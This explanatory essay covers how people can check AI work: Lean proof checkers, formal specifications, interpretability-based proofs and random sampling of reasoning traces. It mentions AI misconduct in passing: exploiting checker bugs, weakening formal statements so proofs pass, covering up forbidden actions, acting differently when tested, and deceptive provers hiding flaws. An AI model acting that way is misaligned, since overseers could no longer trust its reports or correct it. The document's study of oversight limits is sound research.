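A proof checker is itself software, and in the summer of 2026 people found ways to fool Lean's. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) describes an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem, that passed both Lean's kernel and the independent checker nanoda. Like AI monitors, independent checkers can share mistakes, because programmers who implement the same logic can go wrong in the same place.

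*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that this had become urgent because AI models turned out to be very good at finding such bugs, while Lean's users had found very few over many years. Some people worried that an AI told to prove a hard theorem might look for a bug in the checker instead. Breitner has not seen an agent try this without being asked.

He responded with con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it can't accept a false statement, as long as standard set theory is free of contradictions. A bug in the compiler that built con-leche could still make it go wrong. To reduce that risk, Breitner had AI translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, with a proof that the translation follows the same algorithm. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, argues that the same bug is very unlikely to exist in both compilers.

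Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so the new checker depends partly on the old one. Claude also wrote con-leche, under Breitner's close supervision, and most of the Riemann proof that con-leche then accepted. That would be a serious weakness in a monitor, but it matters much less here because other people's checkers also accepted the proof and anyone can write another checker. The remaining risk is that several programs by different people share the same bug and the proof happens to exploit it.

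### What was left for people in OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The Riemann proof was unusually well suited to machine checking because the problem was famous, its statement took only two lines, and a library already contained every definition. The 722 manuscripts OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 were more typical. An unreleased model wrote them, and they gave full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. By Buzzard's count, about 45 percent came with Lean code, so a person or another AI had to read the remaining 400 or so.

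OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code. A kernel catches sign errors that a tired reader misses. Another 14 manuscripts needed repairs within days. In *On mass-produced math* (2026), Leech, Fraser and Grietzer regard this as normal for research at this level.

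Three withdrawals in 722 is a low rate, but it includes only the errors somebody found. For comparison, Tim Gehrunger and colleagues used an AI to look for counterexamples to the main theorems of ordinary mathematics papers. According to Gehrunger's post *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), the AI reported major errors in about 6 percent of papers from January 2025 to July 2026.

Even the manuscripts with Lean code left work for people. For around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code did not even state the main result. One manuscript presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question from 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had published whatever code went with each manuscript and had not claimed that it always covered the main result, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily assume that it did.

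For the other 250 or so, someone still had to confirm that the formal statement was the intended one. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues reported that nobody had. On 12 November, Buzzard wrote that nobody had yet done the tests systematically, though he had no reason to think any would fail. Some of the tests would be quick. For example, one of the strongest results, that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, takes nine lines to state using Mathlib's definition of the function.

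If a kernel accepts a formal proof of a theorem, the theorem is true, but the written proof beside it can still be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a small example in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \geq -1$. The proof factored the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ instead of $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, ChatGPT returned a correct proof that used the right factors. The kernel accepted the Lean proof, but the error remained in the written one.

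Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's separate proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. In one place, the bound in the written proof uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean code proves a weaker bound that uses five. They say only that the Lean code can't confirm the written proof, not that the written proof is wrong. Similarly, a machine check of an answer doesn't establish that the model's reasoning trace is a correct argument for the answer, or that the trace describes how the model found it.

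### What a correct statement costs

Buzzard gives a two-line example of a faulty formal statement. It looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$, if $n \geq 3$ then $a^n + b^n \neq c^n$. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$.

This mistake would do little harm, because nobody could prove the false statement and the failure would lead someone to recheck it. The dangerous mistakes are statements that are true but weaker than intended, since their proofs pass every check. An AI trying to get a proof accepted also has an incentive to produce them, for instance by adding an assumption that makes the problem easier. The system in *Paper2Lean* (2026) translates whole research papers into Lean and can revise statements while it works on the proofs. Four experts compared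 its output for 20 papers with the originals. Lean had accepted everything, but the experts found 21 unfaithful statements in the translations of seven papers.

People who write formal statements by hand also make mistakes. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, spent ten months writing the main theorems of 50 recent papers in Lean, without the proofs. They reviewed each statement in depth, but later audits by AI models revealed mistakes in 11 of the 50. In seven other cases, the published theorem itself lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. They had picked mostly easy cases. Of the 207 papers they considered, they rated 74 in the two hardest categories and formalised none of those, because Mathlib still lacks many of the definitions.

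AI systems proved most of the theorems in much less time than experts had needed to state them precisely. Within seven weeks of the dataset going live, outside teams had submitted accepted formal proofs for 40 of the 50. The comparison is rough, because the teams worked without common rules on computing power, number of attempts or human help.

Even the formal statement of a theorem can be too long to read. In 2026, the company Axiom announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills more than ten thousand pages. The meaning of the formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest of them. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is the right one is that Axiom's system proved it, since a garbled version would probably have been false.

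### Whether an unread proof is knowledge

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem, which began a long debate over whether a proof that no human can survey is a proof (*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, 2026). Three years later, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading the proof, criticising it, simplifying it and using its ideas elsewhere. The three concluded that formal verifications of programs could not earn the same belief, because they are long and dull and nobody puts them through this process.

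DeMillo and Lipton renewed the argument in November 2026, in response to OpenAI's manuscripts. They call the release industrial pollution, because it cost almost nothing to produce and uses up mathematicians' scarce attention. They think a machine-checked proof that nobody can read conveys a single bit of information, verified or not verified. It gives a graduate student no technique to reuse and no idea why the theorem is true.

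The work on the *Annals* theorems supports their warning about specifications. They illustrate it with Euler's formula for solids, that the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces always equals 2. The proof worked for the solids Euler had in mind, but the formula fails for a solid shaped like a picture frame, and mathematicians took a century to define the right class of solids. But their prediction that formal provers will always fail on truly interesting theorems already conflicted with the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem from September, and the Riemann proof contradicts it too. They also cite OpenAI's withdrawals as evidence that the automated process is fragile, but no kernel had checked the withdrawn manuscripts.

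Defenders of formal verification reply that mathematicians already rely on proofs they have not read. No researcher can check every result they use, so they depend on the author's reputation and a few referees. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), de Moura says that Lean lets people who have never met work together, because nobody has to trust a stranger's contribution once the kernel has accepted it. On this view, the kernel's yes-or-no output is very valuable, because an error in an early result can spread through everything built on it.

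The mathematician Benjamin Friedman takes a position between the two in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results that Lean has verified, but regards doing so as an appeal to authority. A proof checker acts as a mechanical sceptic, rejecting every step that doesn't necessarily follow, and Friedman thinks mathematicians still need to be sceptics of this kind themselves. Many supporters of formalisation share some of this concern. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort but warn that a rushed one could do lasting damage.

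The two sides are mostly answering different questions, one about whether a theorem is true and the other about why. The Riemann hypothesis is true, and mathematicians can now use it, but working out why it is true will take longer. Rubinstein's guide to the proof, which he wrote with the help of three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. Whether a machine-checked proof is enough for an overseer depends on its purpose. Someone deciding whether to run a program may only need to know that it can't corrupt the computer's memory, but someone who wants to know why a model recommended a treatment, or whether it would do the same for the next patient, needs the understanding that DeMillo and Lipton find missing.

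### Which claims about an AI's conduct have a specification

Machine checking removes most of the effort of reading a proof, but someone still has to get the specification right. So an overseer can use it only for claims that someone can state exactly, in a form short enough for a person to confirm.

The best candidates are claims about software that an AI has written. In a March 2026 lecture, *Lean*, de Moura described how a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved the new code correct for every input. The natural specification for compression is that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. Cryptographic code often has a natural specification too, which is the mathematics it implements. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) translated cryptographic code from Rust into Lean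 and had AI systems prove it correct. Lean's kernel checked every proof, so the AI could not get a false one accepted. The overseer still has to trust that the translation matches the code that will run.

Even a simple program needs a careful specification. Suppose an AI writes a program to sort a list, and the specification requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list would meet this specification, so an overseer could have a valid proof about a useless program. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

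Claims about what an agent did can also be exact. "The agent opened no file outside this folder" needs no proof if there is a complete record of the agent's actions, because a program can search the record. "This change introduces no security hole" is harder to check. Parts of that claim have specifications, such as that the program never reads memory it should not. But nobody has a complete list of the ways code can be insecure, and a secret password that lets the author in may violate none of the existing specifications.

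Other claims have no formal specification yet. Nobody can define in Lean what it means for a model to have intended to deceive its user, or for a reasoning trace to give the real reason for an answer. Researchers can prove some facts about what a small neural network computes, but such proofs are far from showing that a model meant well. Most of what an overseer looks for in a reasoning trace also lacks a specification, including the unapproved strategy whose steps each look harmless.

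Many real tasks can be only partly checked by a machine. When an AI fixes a bug in a shared code base, a machine can prove that the new code behaves like the old on every input the bug did not affect, provided someone has defined those inputs. The reviewer can then read a ten-line specification instead of a thousand lines of code, but still has to check whatever the specification leaves out, such as whether this was the fix the user wanted. If the specification itself runs to thousands of lines, the reviewer again has too much to read.

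## Shortening the explanation of a neural network

Some claims about a neural network can be specified exactly. "This network gives the right answer on at least 95 percent of all possible inputs" is an example, provided someone has defined the inputs and the right answers. An overseer can prove it by running the network on every input, but most tasks have far too many inputs to do this. Someone who knows how the network arrives at its answers can prove it with less work, because one reason can cover many inputs.

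Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the algorithm inside a trained network. Researchers study its *weights*, the numbers fixed by training, and its *activations*, the numbers it computes for a particular input. They look for a description of these numbers that a person can follow.

### Proving the accuracy of a small network

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used this kind of understanding to write shorter proofs in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network has about 8,300 weights. There are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible lists of four numbers, and the networks get 99.92 percent of them right on average.

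They found the algorithm by examining one network closely, then confirmed that the others work the same way. Each network has a single *attention head*, a component that gives each number in the list a share of its attention and passes on an average of information about the numbers, weighted by those shares. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is smaller by one. For the list 12, 30, 59, 60, about 77 percent of the attention goes to the 60 and 23 percent to the 59. The head then copies this weighted information into the output, and the network answers 60.

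Each proof consists of a calculation and an argument. The calculation takes a network's weights and returns a percentage, the certified accuracy. The argument shows that, for any network of this design, the certified accuracy is never higher than the true accuracy. The proof's length is the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. If the researchers have misunderstood the network, the certified accuracy will be too low, not too high. An overseer could therefore let an untrusted AI supply the idea behind a proof.

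Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies. One runs the network on every list. Another is *cubic*, meaning the computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of possible values, which is 64 here. The other 100 are sub-cubic. The table gives average results, and its last row shows one of the stronger sub-cubic proofs. Some of the other sub-cubic proofs certified almost nothing.

| Proof | Operations | Certified accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
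|---|---|---|---|
| Run every list | $2^{47}$ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% | $2^{30}$ |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ (about 34 million) | 95.3% | $2^{14}$ |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ (about 2 million) | 70.2% | $2^{13}$ |

The cubic proof considers only lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the one in the final position and one other. Because attention produces a weighted average, a mixture of 12 and 30 in the list 12, 30, 60, 41 can't push the network further towards a wrong answer than the worse of the two would alone. If the network is right whenever the remaining places hold only 12s, only 30s or repeats of 60 and 41, it is also right on the mixed list. The proof also assumes the worst about the order of the numbers, although the order hardly matters, and it counts a list as wrong whenever it can't show that the network gets it right. These worst-case assumptions account for the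 missing 4.6 percentage points, since the network answers those lists correctly.

A sub-cubic proof is too short to check every combination of three numbers. It relies on the finding that the attention a number receives depends on its size and hardly at all on the final number. The proof can therefore treat all the numbers well below the largest as one group and check only the group's worst case.

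The shorter proofs save more as the task grows. If the numbers ran up to 127 instead of 63, running every list would take about 32 times as much computation, the cubic proof 8 times and the sub-cubic proof 4 times.

### Why a shorter proof needs more understanding

A proof can leave out an input only if it gives a reason that covers it, and those reasons come from knowing how the network works. Gross and colleagues measured this knowledge by counting the numbers still needed to describe the network's behaviour completely if the proof's assumptions about its structure were true. A proof that runs the network on every list treats it as a black box, so the description needs a separate score for each of the 64 possible answers on each list, or $2^{30}$ numbers. With the cubic proof, it needs about $2^{14}$. Across the strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer numbers to specify.

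Understanding the network also makes it possible to prove a stronger result with about the same amount of computation. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts that depend on the same number. When the number is 1, the first part is −10 and the second is between 9 and 11. When it is 2, the first part is 0 and the second is between −1 and 1. The total is never below −1. A proof that takes the minimum of each part separately gives −11, because it adds the −10 from the first case to the −1 from the second. If the proof first moves the average of the second part, 10 or 0, into the first part, it gives −1. This adjustment raises what the sub-cubic proof in the table certifies from 34.9 to 70.2 percent, for about the same number of operations. It helps only when someone knows which parts vary with which numbers.

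The places where the proofs stayed long also fit this account. Gross and colleagues had no good explanation of how the network performs its copying step, and they found no way to bound that step without a lot of computation. They also learned about the network from a proof that worked. For example, when they replaced one part of the network with its average, the certified accuracy barely changed, so they concluded that this part hardly depends on the final number.

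Among proofs of equal length, certified accuracy was higher for networks that followed the simple attention pattern more closely. The correlation was moderate, explaining about 40 percent of the variation in the clearest case. All of this evidence comes from one simple task.

Interpreting a neural network takes human effort, but work on one network can help interpret others. The researchers studied one network in detail and applied the resulting strategies to the other 150. They also tested the approach on another 604 networks that handle lists of different lengths.

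### How small errors make a guarantee worthless

Even in these small networks, the simple description leaves out a little of what the network does. The main pattern in the attention calculation is about 620 times as strong as the next largest, and the rest looks like noise. The calculation multiplies several matrices together. Replacing each matrix with a simpler one saves work but introduces a small error, and a proof has to bound the combined effect of these errors. Multiplying out the full matrices would show that the effect is very small, but the simpler matrices were meant to avoid that multiplication. Without it, the proof has to assume that the errors combine in the worst possible way. Gross and colleagues found that this assumption overstated the actual error by orders of magnitude and left them with a trivial guarantee.

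A large network has many layers, and each can magnify the errors from the one before. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses a limit of the form

$$e_l \le a_l \, e_{l-1} + t_l$$

where $e_l$ is the largest possible error after layer $l$, $a_l$ is the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input, and $t_l$ is the new error from describing that layer imperfectly. Suppose each layer can at most double a difference and adds an error of 0.01. After 30 layers, the proof can rule out only errors above about 10.7 million. If the errors simply added up, the total would be 0.3.

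In practice, errors in a trained network often stay small. A proof that relies on this has to show why, and Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short reason a person could follow. They suggest estimating the typical case instead of the worst case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety and supported their research, has tried this on the same task. ARC's explanation roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the error terms, and its results are much closer to the true accuracy. However, an estimate can be too high or too low, so the overseer loses the proof's guarantee.

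### Larger networks

Later researchers have handled larger networks by proving less about them. Gross and colleagues had to devise their proofs by hand for a particular task and network design. *Interactions between crosscoder features* removes that step in principle. A *crosscoder* is a second network, trained to rewrite the first network's activations at many layers as a combination of a few *features* from a learned dictionary. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can name, such as text in French. With a general recipe for turning a crosscoder into a proof, nobody would have to write a new proof for each model.

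The paper gives such a recipe and tests it on small language models, mainly one with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. The recipe treats each neuron as if only its strongest feature mattered and counts the effect of the others as error. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounts for only about 30 percent of the total feature strength at a neuron. A change to the training raised this to 80 percent but increased the crosscoder's errors in reproducing the activations by about a fifth. The recipe gives a meaningful guarantee for some single layers, but the errors are still too large to give one for the whole model.

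A proof can also cover only part of a network or a small region of inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) studies *circuits*, subsets of a network's components that reproduce some behaviour by themselves. Researchers usually test a circuit by comparing it with the full network on sample inputs. Hadad and colleagues join the circuit and the full network into one larger network, then use a verification program to prove that their outputs stay close for every input in a continuous region, such as all slight variations of an image. They did this for standard image-recognition networks, where tiny changes to the input could break circuits that had passed the usual test.

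They also show that finding a small circuit takes many such proofs. For a network with 1,000 components, a binary search needs only about ten checks, but it guarantees only that the circuit contains at least one component it can't do without. Making sure that no single component can be removed can take around a million checks. Even then, the circuit may be larger than necessary, because if two components cancel each other out, removing either one breaks the circuit but removing both doesn't.

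*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves statements about where attention goes in language models. Earlier researchers had identified two attention heads in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, that attend to repeated names. Zhang and colleagues tested whether each head's main target stays the same under all sufficiently small changes to the numbers that represent the words. For changes up to a certain size, they could certify this for one head on all 60 test sentences, but for the other on only one sentence. Examining only the original sentences would not have revealed this difference.

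The method takes more computation as the model grows. On GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, each example took about 45 minutes, and Zhang and colleagues could certify 41.1 percent of cases. A search for violations found none in 90.9 percent of cases, so the method probably fails to certify many true claims. In deeper layers, it also relies on a sampled estimate of one error term, with a safety margin. The guarantee covers only very small changes, typically 3 to 7 percent of the change needed to turn a word into its nearest neighbour, so it doesn't cover any rewording of the sentence.

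Andric (2025) tested *BlockCert* on models with up to three billion parameters. It produces a replacement for each block of a model and a certificate that records how closely the two agree. In the experiments, each replacement is a direct copy of the original weights, so it is no shorter than the block it explains. The certificates also apply only to the prompts Andric ran, and one of the GPT-2 tests used two prompts. The certificates let another person confirm the measurements, but they don't reduce how much there is to understand.

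### How small a complete explanation can be

Better techniques may reduce this work, but no technique can reduce it past a certain limit. *Verifiable Explanations Cannot Be Much Smaller Than the Behavior They Explain*, from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, considers standalone explanations. An overseer must be able to use such an explanation to work out the model's output for a given input, and must be able to verify the explanation without access to the model.

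The paper defines the behaviour as a finite list of inputs and outputs. Call this list $T$, and let $L(T)$ be the length of the shortest program that produces the right output for each input. If $|E|$ is the length of the complete explanation, then

$$|E| + c \ge L(T)$$

where $c$ is a constant that covers differences in coding. To see why, suppose that someone has an exact explanation. Adding a short, fixed piece of code that feeds in the inputs and applies the explanation turns it into a program that reproduces $T$. This program can't be shorter than the shortest one, so the explanation can't be much shorter either. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) makes a similar move, turning a fully faithful explanation into a program for the model's function. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) states the consequence for anyone who wants something simpler: an explanation with a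 shorter minimal description than the model must be wrong somewhere.

How far an explanation can be shortened depends on how complicated the behaviour is, and a large model can behave simply. If one of the networks in *Compact Proofs* were always right, "return the largest number" would explain it completely. But the average network gets about 13,400 lists wrong, and an exact explanation must reproduce each mistake. A plain list of those mistakes would take up about 50 kilobytes, while the network's weights take up about 33 kilobytes at the usual 32 bits per weight. A better encoding would shorten the list of mistakes, but it would still be far longer than the rule.

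This is why the paper recommends that researchers report "the whole ledger". Besides the rule that people read, an explanation may need a decoder that translates between the model's activations and human terms, a selector that determines which inputs the rule applies to, and a list of corrections for the cases it gets wrong. It also needs the evidence required to check it. For example, "the model refuses requests for dangerous chemistry" is short, but to test it on a new request, an overseer needs a way to decide what counts as dangerous chemistry. If that takes another neural network, that network is part of the explanation. In the paper's experiments, the full count was much larger than the visible explanation in a variety of models.

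The crosscoder from the previous section shows how much a decoder can add. It has 1,536 features and connects each to 768 numbers at 17 places in the model, once for reading and once for writing. These connections have about 40 million weights in total, comparable to the size of the model itself, and a list of the features with their names would omit all of them.

Nobody can use the theorem to calculate the minimum size of an explanation for a particular model, because no algorithm can find the shortest program for every behaviour. It is more useful as a warning that an explanation much smaller than any known program for the same behaviour is probably incomplete. The theorem doesn't apply to the short proofs of Gross and colleagues, whose verifier has the network's weights and confirms only a minimum accuracy.

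An overseer who needs less than an exact, complete explanation may therefore be able to use a smaller one. *Provably efficient succinct and precise explanations* considers sets of facts about an input that determine a model's answer. Suppose a loan model rejects people who have no income, except in a rare combination of other circumstances. "No income" then predicts the answer 99 percent of the time, but an explanation without errors has to include everything that could trigger the exception. Confirming that there are no errors can also take far more work. If 50 other yes-or-no facts could vary, there are about $10^{15}$ cases to run.

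A shorter, less accurate explanation saves work only if its errors are easy to describe or the overseer can tolerate them. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) counts both how complex an explanation is and how much correction it needs to match the model. It proposes setting a minimum level of accuracy first, then looking for the simplest explanation that reaches it. But which explanation is simplest depends partly on who reads it and what they already know.

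Local explanations cover only inputs similar to a given one, which moves the difficulty to selecting the right explanation for each input. *Auditing local explanations is hard* examines whether an outside auditor could catch a company that gives inconsistent explanations for its decisions. The auditor can compare the company's decisions and explanations, but may need an impractically large number of them when the inputs have many features. For example, if each explanation covers half the range of each of 20 features, it applies to about one in a million possible inputs. An auditor who picks inputs at random would rarely find a second one covered by the same explanation to compare with the first.

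### Explanations that only a machine can read

ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* allows explanations that are too long for a person to read. Its example is the fact that the words "happy" and "smile" tend to appear together in the output of GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. ARC hoped that an explanation of such a fact would need no more parameters than the model. At one second per parameter, a person would need about 5,500 years to read an explanation of that size, but a computer could check it.

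If researchers can define exactly what counts as an explanation and write a program that checks one, finding an explanation becomes a search problem that a computer could work on while training the model. Training changes the model in small steps. If each step required only an equally small change to the explanation, keeping the explanation up to date would take about as much computation as the training.

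The hope is compatible with the ICML theorem, which rules out explanations much smaller than the behaviour, because ARC would accept one as large as the model. But ARC gives a counterexample to the simplest version of the hope. The Game of Life is a simulation in which a few rules, about 200 bits in all, determine which cells in a grid live or die. Some regularities in the grid result from patterns of hundreds of cells, so explaining them can take more space than stating the rules. However, such a pattern matters only if it appears often enough, and a computer search can find it about as quickly as the simulation produces it. ARC therefore proposed a weaker conjecture, that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding and running the model. It knew of no strong argument that this holds in the worst case, and no convincing counterexample.

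An explanation that nobody can read could still help people oversee a model. Suppose a model controls a building's security and predicts that a camera will show a smiling face. The usual reason is that a person is standing there, but the model could also predict this because someone will tamper with the camera. ARC wants a computer to check whether the usual explanation accounts for the prediction in a new case, and to raise an alarm if it doesn't. As with a proof checker, people would have to trust the definition and the checking program. They would learn from an alarm that the prediction had an unusual cause, but might not learn what it was.

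ARC thought that finding explanations was the riskiest part of this plan. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* still describes the aim as combining interpretability with formal verification, so that people could use their understanding of a network to verify that it won't behave dangerously in unforeseen situations. Nobody has done this for a large language model.

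### Describing internal activity in words

A much shorter explanation describes what a model's activations represent in a few sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models to produce such descriptions. The *verbalizer* receives the activations at one point in the original model's computation and writes a description. The *reconstructor* predicts the activations from that description alone. Both start as copies of the original model, and training rewards them when the predicted activations are close to the real ones.

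Anthropic used the method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model seemed to believe it was being tested but did not write this down. A reader of its reasoning trace would miss these cases. The researchers then confirmed their case studies with other methods.

They needed that confirmation because the training does not directly reward accurate descriptions. A description might help the reconstructor by using words that mean something different to a person. Both models began as copies of the model being described, so they may also share its mistakes. The explanation is also far from small if we count everything needed to check it. The overseer reads a few sentences, but the evidence for them depends on a reconstructor that began as a copy of the whole model.

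The system in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (Feng, 2026) describes a pattern of activity by writing example texts that should produce it, which makes the description easier to check. The overseer runs an example through the original model once and measures how closely the activity matches. With the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.6-27B, the examples activated 89 percent of a set of dictionary features that the system had not seen in training. This check can show that a text about forged invoices strongly activates a certain pattern, but someone still has to work out whether the pattern stands for forgery, invoices or something else the examples have in common.

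### What the work costs

People do much of the work of interpretability, and it has been slow. In 2025, Anthropic introduced *attribution graphs*, which are diagrams of how features inside a model influence one another and lead to its answer to a single prompt. Anthropic said that understanding one took a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt only tens of words long, and that the graphs captured only a fraction of the model's computation. If each graph took three hours, understanding the graphs for 10,000 prompts would take 30,000 hours, compared with 13,300 hours to read 10,000 traces of 20,000 words each in the earlier example. AI agents can now do some of this analysis, but an overseer then has to check their work.

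Two of the leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) reported that the Google DeepMind team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could measure progress directly. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic. The team had found it difficult to give a full account of a model's mechanisms, and it now favours work that can help with safety within about 18 months.

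Much of Lindsey's case rests on urgency. One reason is that models' written reasoning is becoming less complete. Another is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so. Tools that translate activations into text are practical enough that Anthropic has built monitors on them, but the team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

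Cammarata disputes that complete understanding is so far off. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that most neurons in modern models have a role that a person can recognise, and that researchers underestimated this because their tools were poor and the early networks they studied were flawed. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter language model, left about 2 to 4 percent of the neurons' roles unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI judged about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. If the new estimate holds up, researchers could study a model's own neurons without first training a dictionary, which would remove one of the largest items from the full count.

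Even if we knew what each neuron does, verifying the whole model's behaviour would still take a lot of computation. Gross and colleagues understood most of what their networks did, and the part they left out was tiny in comparison. But one of their stronger sub-cubic proofs certified only 70.2 percent accuracy for networks that were right 99.92 percent of the time.

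## Checking a random sample

An overseer who can accept a small, known chance of error can learn more about a network's accuracy from sampling than from the short proofs in the previous section. One of those small networks would give two or three wrong answers on 3,000 random lists, which is enough to show that its accuracy is well above 99 percent. The overseer doesn't need to know how the network works. The same method applies to reasoning traces, the steps of an argument or the clauses of a contract, but it is useful only if the overseer can tolerate a few flaws.

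### What a clean sample shows

Suppose that a share $p$ of a large collection of items is flawed, and a checker picks items at random. Each pick is sound with probability $1-p$, so the probability that $n$ picks miss every flaw is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

If 1 percent of the items are flawed, 300 random checks will find at least one flaw about 95 percent of the time, because the probability of missing every flaw is $0.99^{300}$, or 4.9 percent.

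The formula also shows what an overseer can conclude from finding nothing. Setting the probability of a clean sample to 5 percent gives

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. After $n$ clean checks, the overseer can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the flawed share is below about $3/n$. This means that if the share were any higher, a clean sample would turn up less than 5 percent of the time. Statisticians call it the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who reported operations without a single complication. A surgeon with 100 such operations can't rule out a complication rate of 3 percent.

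The size of the collection hardly matters unless it is very small. If 1 percent of the items are flawed, 300 checks are about as likely to find a flaw among ten million items as among 10,000. The formula assumes that the checker could pick the same item twice. If each item can be picked only once, a sample with no flaws is slightly less likely than the formula implies, so the bound is conservative, as *SignalCount* (2026) points out for a system that estimates how many records in a database fit a description.

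In the earlier example, a model produced 10,000 traces a day and each took 80 minutes to read. Five people together could read 30 random traces a day. If all 900 traces they read in 30 days are clean, the share of bad traces is below about 3/900, or one in 300. That still allows up to about 33 bad traces a day, or 1,000 over the month. If ten traces a day were bad, all 900 traces in the sample would still be clean 41 percent of the time.

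Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million checks that find nothing. The model in the example would need 300 days to produce that many traces, and people would need four million hours, or about 2,000 working years, to read them. Some serious events are even rarer. The search Stan described found four incidents in 481 million transcripts, or about one in 120 million. A random sample of a million transcripts would have had less than a 1 percent chance of including any of them.

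### When checks are not independent

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this arithmetic to tests in which people try to get harmful output from a model. AdvBench, a common test set, has 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers to them, its rate of harmful answers to such prompts is probably below 0.57 percent. But this result would hardly help distinguish a rate of 0.1 percent from one of 0.05 percent, because it is 77 percent as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one.

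Both calculations assume that the 520 answers are roughly independent. If the model detects the test and behaves well until it ends, all the answers are clean for the same reason, and 520 of them may provide little more evidence than one. Sampling traces from ordinary use reduces this problem, because the model writes them before anyone has chosen which to read.

Repeated attempts at a single task are not independent samples of what a model does across tasks either. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero results published by AI developers. OpenAI's result came from repeated runs of one task, while Anthropic's counted tasks on which the model had 30 attempts each. An overseer can't use either number as $n$ in the formula. Some published zeros come without a number of attempts, so an overseer can't calculate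 a bound from them.

### How many wrong steps an argument can survive

A clean sample supports a robust argument because the argument needs only most of its steps to be right. For an argument with 10,000 steps, the number of checks depends on how many wrong steps it would take to overturn the conclusion:

| Wrong steps needed to overturn the conclusion | Random checks for a 95 percent chance of finding one |
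|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 30 |
| 100 | about 300 |
| 10 | about 2,600 |
| 1 | 9,500 |

If a single wrong step is fatal to a 10,000-step argument, checking 300 random steps gives only a 3 percent chance of finding it. An overseer who wants a 95 percent chance has to check 95 percent of the steps, which saves almost no work. Sampling therefore fails on arguments that one error can invalidate, such as long derivations.

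Checking about 300 randomly chosen traces and finding no violations is enough to support the claim that fewer than 1 percent of the traces contain one. The more brittle claim that no trace contains a violation requires checking nearly all of them.

When steps are sampled at random, a deceptive prover can't make a flaw harder to find by choosing where to put it, because every step is equally likely to be checked. The prover's best response is to use as few flaws as possible, and one is enough if the argument fails when any step is wrong. Interactive proofs and debates are attempts to catch that one flaw without reading the whole argument.

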